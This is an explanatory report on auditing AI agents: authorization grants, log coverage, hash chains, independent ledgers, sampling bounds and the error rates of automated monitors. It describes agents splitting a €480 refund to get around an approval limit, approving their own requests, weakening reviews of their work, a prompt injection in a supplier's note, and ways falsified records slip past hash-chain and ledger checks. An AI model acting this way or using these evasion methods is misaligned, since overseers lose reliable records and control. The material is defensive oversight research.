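When an agent's interface asks for confirmation, the software under audit both asks the question and records the answer. A grant comes from a separate system, the authorization server, which signs the person in, shows what access the agent has requested, records the approval and issues a permission that other systems can verify. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several security firms, says that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent has to tie them to a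 grant from the server. An agent can also obtain a grant on its own behalf, with no person involved, but those grants don't count under P-7.

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with a successor that keeps the rule. Zhao cites the successor. In the March case, the firm's own policy makes the grant compulsory; neither text creates a legal duty.

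Grants are harder to use in practice than confirmations. Kasselman and colleagues suggest sending the request to an app on the person's phone, but concede that the existing protocol fits poorly when approval is needed halfway through a task. A firm that adopts a policy like P-7 today may have to build part of the approval route itself.

### Why one exception is enough

Zhao proves that support needs much more evidence than contradiction. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and logged both. Now suppose it also sent a third without a grant and left that one out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Anyone who reads only that log could be wrong whether they answer "supported" or "contradicted", so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict has to return "undecidable".

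Signing the log doesn't help, because the missing email changes none of the signed entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify 28 records, and a hash chain verified on all of them. A gateway log would distinguish the two histories, because the third email would appear in it.

The argument applies to approvals too. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a person approved the recipient and the attachment, it could contain the same entries even if nobody had given approval.

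Disproving the claim is easier because a single breach is enough. If the gateway and the agent's own log show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log has no grant covering it, the claim is false regardless of what other emails went unrecorded.

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. It also assumes that the gateway and the authorization server accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their logs. Finally, it assumes that an approval recorded under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

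The assumption about the account holder is weakest when an agent works inside an employee's own account, because an agent that could reach the approval page in the employee's open browser might approve its own request. Sending the request to a separate device, as Kasselman and colleagues propose, makes that less likely.

Whether a log counts as independent also depends on who is relying on it. In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department the gateway log. A manager investigating the team that runs the agent can reasonably treat both as independent. A client reading the firm's public claim has less reason to, since the whole firm benefits from a good verdict. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is too harsh for a log kept by a department with no stake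 in the agent, but the client would still want someone outside the firm to have seen the original records.

### Six common claims

Zhao applies the definition to six claims that operators commonly make. Each has a part that no record in the method can settle.

| Claim as companies state it | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the model, its tool definitions and each control, and match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
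| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison, in both directions, of the agent's log with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | For each action, a grant that a person approved, valid at the time and covering the details | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
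| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the action and approval records above | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures that match a checkpoint held by another party, plus a test of completeness against a record the agent doesn't write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
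| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" | The version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The claim about documentation can mislead even when it is true. Zhao cites a US government draft on AI documentation that covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. A firm could follow the draft and still not disclose that its approval step was switched off.

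The last claim concerns over-privilege, which means giving an agent more permissions than its task needs. Zhao illustrates it with CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped to build, with 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of rules for spotting excess permissions scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A buyer who saw only that score would not know that flagging every configuration scored 0.601, or that the rules ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources and did slightly worse than flagging everything on two of them. The buyer would also not know that on another source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations got a perfect score because of how the creators had built that data.

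### What the approver understood

The approval claim has the most important gap, because readers are likely to take "a person approves every external email" to mean that someone considered each one. A grant shows only that a person approved a recipient and a file, not that they knew what was in the file.

Hossain and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next step, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) and scored 57.1% on comprehension. Even with the best of the four interfaces, which restated the restriction and linked the request to the earlier steps behind it, they approved 29 of 120 (24.2%) and scored 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the best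 interface's advantage over a plain chronological log of the same facts may have been due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and the volunteers may have been less careful than employees who face consequences for mistakes.

Their main example would also pass Zhao's test. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. If a person approved that request through an authorization server, the grant would name the right recipient and hash. The email would satisfy P-7, and a "supported" verdict on the March claim would be correct, even though the auditor had received the invoice rows the user wanted to withhold.

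Asking people more often may make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts gave too little information for a sound decision, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

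These findings support Zhao's preference for approving a limited batch of actions at once rather than confirming each one. They don't show that people read a list of 20 documents more carefully than 20 separate prompts, and Zhao offers no measurements of this.

### Where the method stops

P-7 is easy to check because it concerns structure. A program can test whether a grant exists, whether it names the recipient and whether the hashes match. The rule "The agent discloses nothing identifying" can't be checked this way because it depends on the meaning of what the agent discloses. Nian and colleagues exclude such rules from their framework and list them as an open problem.

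Garg and colleagues' study of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, suggests how much this excludes. They estimated that software could check every condition in 17 of the law's 84 clauses on sending health information, and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. A person has to check other conditions, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. A language model could now judge whether each email identifies someone, but its judgements would have an error rate, which Zhao's definition of "supported" does not allow.

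A firm can sometimes replace a rule about meaning with one about structure. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that no external call may follow access to a certain class of data unless a sanitising step comes between them. An auditor can check this rule from a good log. The sanitising step might still miss a name, so the firm should publish the structural rule it checked.

Zhao also leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be to matter to a reader), so the verdicts are coarse. The invented firm sent 4,000 external emails, checked 400 and found three without approval. Those three contradict its claim that a person approved every email, just as 2,000 breaches would. If all 400 had been approved, the claim would be undecidable, because nobody had examined the other 3,600. The firm would do better to claim that its breach rate was below a stated level, with a decision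 rule written for a sample. Zhao's four elements allow such a claim, but the three verdicts as defined apply only to claims about every action.

A company can also fill in all four elements and say very little. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested a format for recording decisions and found that the format's automatic check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. A false record also passed every check, because nothing inside a record can show that it is true. Brandes argues that a record should state what it does not establish, since people read words like "accepted" too broadly. People can misread "supported" in the same way, so a firm that publishes the verdict on its March emails should add that the verdict does not establish what the approvers understood.

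Zhao has not tested the method, so nobody yet knows how well it works on a real deployment. Zhao describes a suitable test, which would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign a shortened log. The test would count correct verdicts and false accusations, and time each check. Firms might not use the method if checks take too long, since a claim about every email in March requires a match for every delivery.

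## Keeping records that an outsider can check

An auditor can determine whether a claim about an agent is true only if the records contain the fields the policy depends on, and if nobody with a stake in the result could have changed the records unnoticed. In the example used here, an invented online shop has an agent that answers complaints and can issue refunds. The shop's policy requires a supervisor to approve any refund above €200 before the agent pays it.

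### What a record has to hold

Nian and colleagues derive their five dimensions of auditability from the parts of a complete audit finding: the action, the circumstances in which the agent took it, whether it complied, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part needs its own evidence, so a log can be strong on four dimensions and still not support a finding.

| Dimension | What the auditor asks | How Nian and colleagues measure it | How the refund log could fail |
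|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the needed fields in each entry | It shows a refund but omits the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Share of the run's phases in the log; size of the gaps | It omits an attempt that the payment system blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the log can settle | It has no field for approvals |
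| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them | It names the agent but not the employee who gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-level scale, from no protection to signatures | An administrator can edit old entries |

Action recoverability needs two measures, coverage and completeness, because a log can list every action without describing any of them properly. Suppose a shop's agent issued 1,000 refunds and 980 appear in the log, so coverage is 98%. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct a refund and each entry holds three, the entries are 60% complete. The shop could truthfully advertise the 98% without mentioning the 60%. To calculate coverage, it needs to get the total of 1,000 from a source other than the log.

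Lifecycle coverage matters when an agent tries something, fails and tries again. Suppose it attempts a €480 refund, the payment system blocks it for lack of approval, and the agent then issues three refunds of €160. A log of completed payments would show three refunds, each within the limit. Only the blocked attempt suggests that the agent was getting around the rule. Nian and colleagues consider lifecycle coverage one of the most neglected dimensions in existing tools. They concede that their measure doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

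An auditor also needs to know how the company had set up the system at the time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which model version was live, which prompt templates it used and who approved the release. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers kept in the same record as technical changes.

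Responsibility for an AI agent's action can run through five layers, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026): the human user, the deployer, the coordinating agent, any sub-agents, and the tool that carries out the action. The paper reviews 89 sources and argues that a consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge. It found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. It also points out that a tool can pass hidden instructions to the agent, so a shop whose agent makes payments should record what the agent had read before each one.

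*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) turns similar requirements into a concrete entry with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The entry leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the model provider may forbid customers to log it. But Anthropic relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning when it investigated its security incidents, and a firm that keeps none will find it harder to explain why an agent acted as it did.

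Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs, then searched for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct entry. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller difference.

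### How one missing field blocks a finding

Suppose the shop's log contains this entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:07:31 |
| Agent | refunds-2 |
| Tool | issue_refund |
| Order | 5512 |
| Amount | €480 |
| Result | Paid |

To check the approval rule, the auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the approver and the time of approval, but the entry records only the amount and the time of payment. The auditor can tell that the rule applies, because €480 is more than €200, but not whether the agent followed it. The entry would look the same whether a supervisor had approved the refund at 14:05 or nobody had approved it.

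The shop has to add the missing fields before the period starts, because later analysis can't recover facts that nobody recorded, and more entries of this kind don't help.

The fields don't all have to be in one log. The shop's approval system might have recorded that a supervisor approved €480 for order 5512 at 14:05:10. The auditor could then match the two logs by order number, unless the order had two refunds of €480 and only one approval. The shop can prevent this ambiguity by giving each approval its own number and including that number in the refund entry.

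### Append-only logs, hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, the log is append-only, so the storage system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. This protection depends on how well the storage system is controlled.

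Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which each entry also stores the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. The table shows three entries, with invented fingerprints cut to three characters.

| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, agent opens order 5512 | None | 3fa |
| 2 | 14:07, agent refunds €480 | 3fa | b81 |
| 3 | 14:09, agent emails the customer | b81 | 60c |

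Suppose someone later changes €480 to €180 to bring the refund under the limit. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 can detect the edit, because the result is d27 but entry 3 still stores b81.

A person who controls the whole file could go further and replace b81 with d27 in entry 3, then recalculate everything after it. The rewritten chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in 60c. The shop therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone outside as it goes along, so that an auditor can compare it with the one at the end of the file.

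Suppose the agent also paid a €90 refund at 14:08 and the harness never wrote an entry for it. Entry 3 still follows entry 2 and stores b81, and every fingerprint matches. The check passes because the chain protects only what the harness wrote.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them but not at the last entry, because no later entry stored its fingerprint. They closed this gap by sealing entries in batches of 100 with a combined fingerprint. An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person, but publishing the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain exposed this in all ten trials. None of these measures reveals an action that never reached the recorder, and the researchers say that completeness is not one of their goals.

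Level 3 adds a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from an entry or a batch. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm, without access to the firm's systems, that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. But if the harness holds the key, it can also sign false entries. Nian and colleagues note that timing matters too. A firm that signs its March log in April can prove that nobody has changed the log since the signing, but the signature won't reveal earlier changes.

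### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

In September 2026, Dai and colleagues tested how useful agent records are to someone who didn't see the agent run. They first checked the source code of 16 open-source frameworks for running agents for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote the log and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen kept no comparable log.

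A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor also found no qualifying framework and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Human annotators checked other parts of the survey but not this one. Four of the frameworks were nearly dormant, though the list also included OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The method needs public source code, so the survey excluded Claude Code, and its result doesn't cover the records that closed commercial products keep.

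Dai and colleagues made aider, a coding tool, produce 28 falsified records that passed a hash-chain check. The records left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and included a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

They also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. Such gaps were less common in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

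The refused calls never ran, so a count of completed actions would still be right. But an auditor looking for attempts would be misled, because the record gives no sign that anything is missing. A buyer can test a product for similar gaps without its source code by running the agent on a task with a known number of actions, including simultaneous tool calls, a call with an invalid value and a blocked attempt. The buyer would then compare the exported log with the systems the agent acted on.

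### What careful readers miss

Records of an agent's work can help a reviewer find faults in its code, provided the records are true. Dai and colleagues gave records of coding runs to models from three vendors and asked what had gone wrong in the software. The three models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code.

The readers did much worse at spotting falsified records. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than by guessing. The results therefore apply only to careful tampering.

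| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, since Gemini caught more altered records but also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered ones. Even Sonnet's false alarm rate of 5% is high when tampering is rare. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, a reader with Sonnet's rates would flag about 5 of them and about 50 unaltered ones.

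Missing replies were even harder to detect. The researchers asked two of the models, Sonnet and DeepSeek, directly whether aider's records were faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest records. Sonnet did flag all 14 records with an invented sentence, so asking directly can help detect additions.

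The models also overrated their evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and mark whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported them. The share of quotations they marked as supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. A reviewer who cites the log as confirmation may therefore be repeating the agent's description of its own work.

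### Comparing the log with a second writer's record

A second writer is a system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Dai and colleagues built one by placing a logging program between the harness and the model, and another recorder where the agent started processes and changed files. They call the combined record a ledger. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An item found only in the ledger was an omission, and an item found only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite.

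In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. They used three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered 66 records. The comparison caught 64 of them: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 removals. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped those tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared unaltered records with ledgers from other runs, and the software flagged every one.

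In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations across five record formats, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. After they added exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes or handles itself, it flagged only one original. A firm that sets up a comparison like this should expect false alarms at first, while it learns how its systems write their logs.

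The researchers then gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false items past the check. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts. Copying a genuine sentence to another place worked in all 35 attempts, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A revised rule, which let each ledger item account for only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. The shop would need the same rule, or one real payment could be used to support two refund entries.

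A ledger of model traffic can miss false information if the harness gives the model the same false information. In one experiment, the researchers changed failing software test results into passing ones before they reached either the model or the ledger, so the ledger recorded the false results. The process recorder had kept the test program's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

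Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and found they matched the ledger exactly. A company whose provider keeps no such copies would have to ask outsiders to trust its own ledger.

These results come from 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, run in a sandbox whose only route to the outside passed through the logging program. The catch rate of 64 in 66 may not hold for a business agent that uses a browser, a mailbox and several cloud services, because such an agent has many routes to the outside, and some may be recorded only by the agent itself.

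For some actions, though, a second system already keeps a record, as the mail gateway does for the document agent. The shop's payment processor records every refund, so the shop can compare those records with the agent's log. If the log lists a refund that the processor never made, the entry is false or the payment failed. The processor's records don't show whether a supervisor approved a refund, so the shop still needs its approval system's log.

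Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, extend the idea to chains of companies. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If each party kept its own record and passed along a shared identifier, an auditor could find where the request went wrong. They note that an agent's own record doesn't give a third party proof that would hold up if the agent's operator later denied what happened. Their proposal is an individual draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted.

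### What good records cost

Checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool that some of them built. It intercepts each call, checks it against policy and writes a signed entry in a hash chain. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice. Aegis also wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which could annoy a shop's customers more than the delay would. Nobody outside the group has repeated these measurements.

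The storage needed depends on what the company keeps. In simulated runs, Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for a plain log. A million entries a day would take up about 187 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. A ledger kept by a second writer takes additional space. Dai and colleagues put the minimum size of theirs at 1.08 times that of the records it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times as large as the records, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 entries costs an estimated $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. None of these figures includes the staff time needed to investigate mismatches.

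Privacy is a harder problem, because a refund log detailed enough for an audit may hold names, addresses and complaints about medical products, while firms are expected under data-protection law to keep as little personal data as they can. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but offer no worked-out solution.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution. They encrypt each entry's contents and store them apart from the chain, which holds only fingerprints and basic facts such as the tool and the time. The shop could give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. It could also destroy an entry's key to make that entry unreadable without breaking the chain. But the system derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so the shop would have to destroy or replace the batch key too. The researchers leave open whether destroying keys would count as erasure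 under European law.

The shop also has to decide how long to keep each record. If it audits refunds every three months but its approval system deletes entries after 30 days, the auditor will find approvals for only the last third of the period. The shop has to keep every log that a claim depends on until the audit is over, and longer if customers can dispute the result.

Reconstructing a run afterwards is a poor substitute for recording it as it happens. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. It identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units of text that models write in. But a firm has to build in the signals before the run, and the method can't check a policy or repair an altered record.

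### Where logging standards stand

Two general standards for AI logs are close to completion. One is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), which went to an international vote that ended on 10 February 2026. It sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events, according to a project page of the German standards body (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). By June it was at the final-draft stage, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

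The European counterpart is prEN 18229-1, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) presents as a draft for comment. It is meant mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is intended to support the EU AI Act. The draft covers events that help a deployer monitor a system. Its contents list puts all the general requirements on storage, retention, log protection and privacy on a single page, so they are probably not very detailed. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, about six months before the Act's first logging duties apply.

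IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the July version of the draft on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues, is more specific about agents. It requires durable, tamper-evident audit logs. Each record must at least identify the agent, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorization decision and the time, and include a number that links related entries. It must also note any risk assessment behind the decision and any later withdrawal of access.

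These fields would settle many questions about permission. But the minimum list omits the action's result, so the shop could comply without recording whether a refund went through. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, and it leaves the retention period to each deployer. It also doesn't require a second writer, so a harness that signed its own incomplete log might satisfy the rule on tampering.

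Many agents reach company systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that a July 2026 release let companies centrally control which agents may use which systems. The protocol still has no built-in standard for tracing and logging, so two tools connected to the same agent may keep quite different records. A deployer that wants to compare them has to specify the fields and shared identifiers itself.

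## Reviewing the actions: sample sizes, automated reviewers and error rates

Even with good records, someone has to check them against the policy. If the shop pays a few hundred refunds a month, a supervisor can read them all, but AI developers have far more to read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's own reports, AI models at the company flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. Since the models flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts.

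A program can check the shop's €200 approval rule by matching payments with approvals. But people or an AI model must use judgement to check a rule such as "refund only complaints that our returns terms cover", and to review entries that the program can't match. A company can have an AI model read everything, or have people read either a random sample or the riskiest cases.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
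|---|---|---|
| A model reads every action | Suspicious actions anywhere in the log | How many violations it missed, unless someone has measured its catch rate |
| People read a random sample | A violation rate for all actions, with a margin of error | Most rare violations, because few or none will fall in the sample |
| People read the riskiest cases | Violations where they would do most damage | A violation rate for all actions |

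### What a random sample can show

If a reviewer draws *n* actions at random and finds no violations, the true violation rate *p* may still be above zero, because the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Random actions reviewed, all clean | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
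|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Making the upper bound on the violation rate ten times tighter requires reviewing ten times as many actions. The size of the log hardly matters, which helps large deployers. Reviewing 300 actions out of a million gives almost the same bound as reviewing 300 out of 10,000. But even a low rate can mean many violations in a large log, since 0.1% of a million actions is 1,000. The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation in the sample. If the reviewer spots only half of them, the bound rises to about 6/*n*, or 2% when no violations are found in 300 actions.

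A sample that contains violations gives a range for the true violation rate. In a sample of 400 of the document agent's March emails, three were unapproved. The 95% interval is therefore about 0.3% to 2.2%, or roughly 10 to 90 of the 4,000 emails. If the firm finds five unapproved emails in April's sample of 400, that isn't good evidence that the agent got worse.

All of this assumes that the reviewer draws actions one at a time from the whole log. Reading everything in one session, meaning one run of the agent, is quicker, but the actions in a session share the same user, instructions and any misunderstanding the agent started with, so they tend to go right or wrong together. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 clean actions from ten sessions of 30. If each session were either entirely clean or entirely bad, that would amount to only ten observations, and the upper bound on the error rate would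 be 26% instead of 1%. For real sessions, the bound falls somewhere between the two.

Violations can also cluster by user. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and checked, among other things, whether agents weakened a review of their work without permission. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules for the agents to break. A sample that missed this user would have suggested a much lower rate. The shop can avoid the problem of clustering by session if it draws 300 separate refunds and reads the rest of each session only for context, or if it draws 300 sessions and reports the share that contain a violation.

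### Picking cases by risk

A reviewer who checks a random sample spends most of their time on harmless actions. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* argues that risk should determine how closely companies watch each agent, and that engineering budgets determine it now. The argument is sensible, though incomplete. A shop that reviews its largest refunds will probably find the most expensive mistakes sooner than one that reviews refunds at random.

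The shop can't turn the result into an overall rate, though. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, shows how far off such a rate could be. People reviewed 2,690 of them and confirmed a behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a task, in 1,676, or 62%. But METR had instructed the models to misbehave in most of those runs and found others through keyword searches and suspicious scores. It warns that the frequencies in the collection don't measure how often agents behave this way.

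Combining the two methods solves the problem. Suppose the shop paid 10,000 refunds above €200, 500 of them above €1,000. It reads all 500 large ones and finds ten violations, then draws 300 at random from the other 9,500 and finds none. The upper bound for the smaller refunds is 1%, or about 95 violations, so the shop can report ten violations among the large refunds and at most about 105 overall. If it had read only the large ones, it could not have estimated the number of violations among the other 9,500.

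### What a model's flags mean

Suppose an agent takes one million actions and 100 of them break the policy. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none of them, so the company has a model review every action. The model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the clean actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
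| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real violation. At five minutes a flag, staff would need about 840 hours to find the 90 violations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,090 flags to read, while raising the catch rate to 99% would catch nine more violations but save no time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an economic model of a regulator and a firm. In that model, when people have limited time to review what an AI flags, partial spending on AI monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence.

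Human reviewers also need to know the subject, beyond being able to sort alerts, to judge a flagged action. Tech Policy Press gives the example of an agent that signs up new clients and may have broken a compliance rule. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against someone.

To estimate how many violations the model missed, the company could have people read a random sample of the unflagged actions. If they read 3,000, which is already a lot of reading, and find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%, or about 990 missed violations among the 989,911 unflagged actions. That result is consistent with the model having caught 90 of 100 violations (90%) or 90 of 1,080 (about 8%).

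Having a model read everything can also be expensive. When METR and Redwood Research examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries from the attack on Hugging Face, their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They had planned two days on site and needed six. Those transcripts were very long, so routine review of refunds should cost far less per action.

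An audit can use fewer tokens if a first check decides when to call the more expensive model. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this approach in two simulated systems of several agents. In each system, the audit caught all ten attacks and raised no false alarms on ten harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than a full audit in one system and 86% fewer in the other. But twenty harmless runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because by the same arithmetic as before, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

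Reviews of this kind also happen after the agent has acted. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread quickly. Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the delay between a violation and its discovery. A shop that catches 90% of bad refunds within a day may be able to recover some of the money, but this will be harder if it catches them three months later.

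### Testing the reviewer with known violations

The company can measure the catch rate directly by adding known violations. Staff copy the log, insert 200 actions that break the policy, and don't tell the reviewers which ones they are. If the model flags 180, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. Since the model caught 90 real violations, the total is then probably near 100, rather than anything up to 1,080.

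The estimate holds only for violations like the ones staff inserted. If all 200 were refunds for complaints that plainly fell outside the returns terms, the test doesn't show how the model would handle a customer's plausible but false story. An agent that hides what it does is even harder to catch. Staff should vary the test cases, base some on past incidents, and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

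The test also has to cover the whole review. Companies with many flags often filter them again before people see them, and those filters can throw out real violations. If the model flags 90% of the inserted cases, a filter passes on 90% of those, and the people recognise 80% of what reaches them, the whole review catches about 65%. The company could still truthfully advertise the model's 90%.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their review of internal agents with invented transcripts of harmful behaviour, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI finds that outsiders still can't judge how well either company's review works. Anthropic reports how often its models flag the invented transcripts but not how many reach a person.
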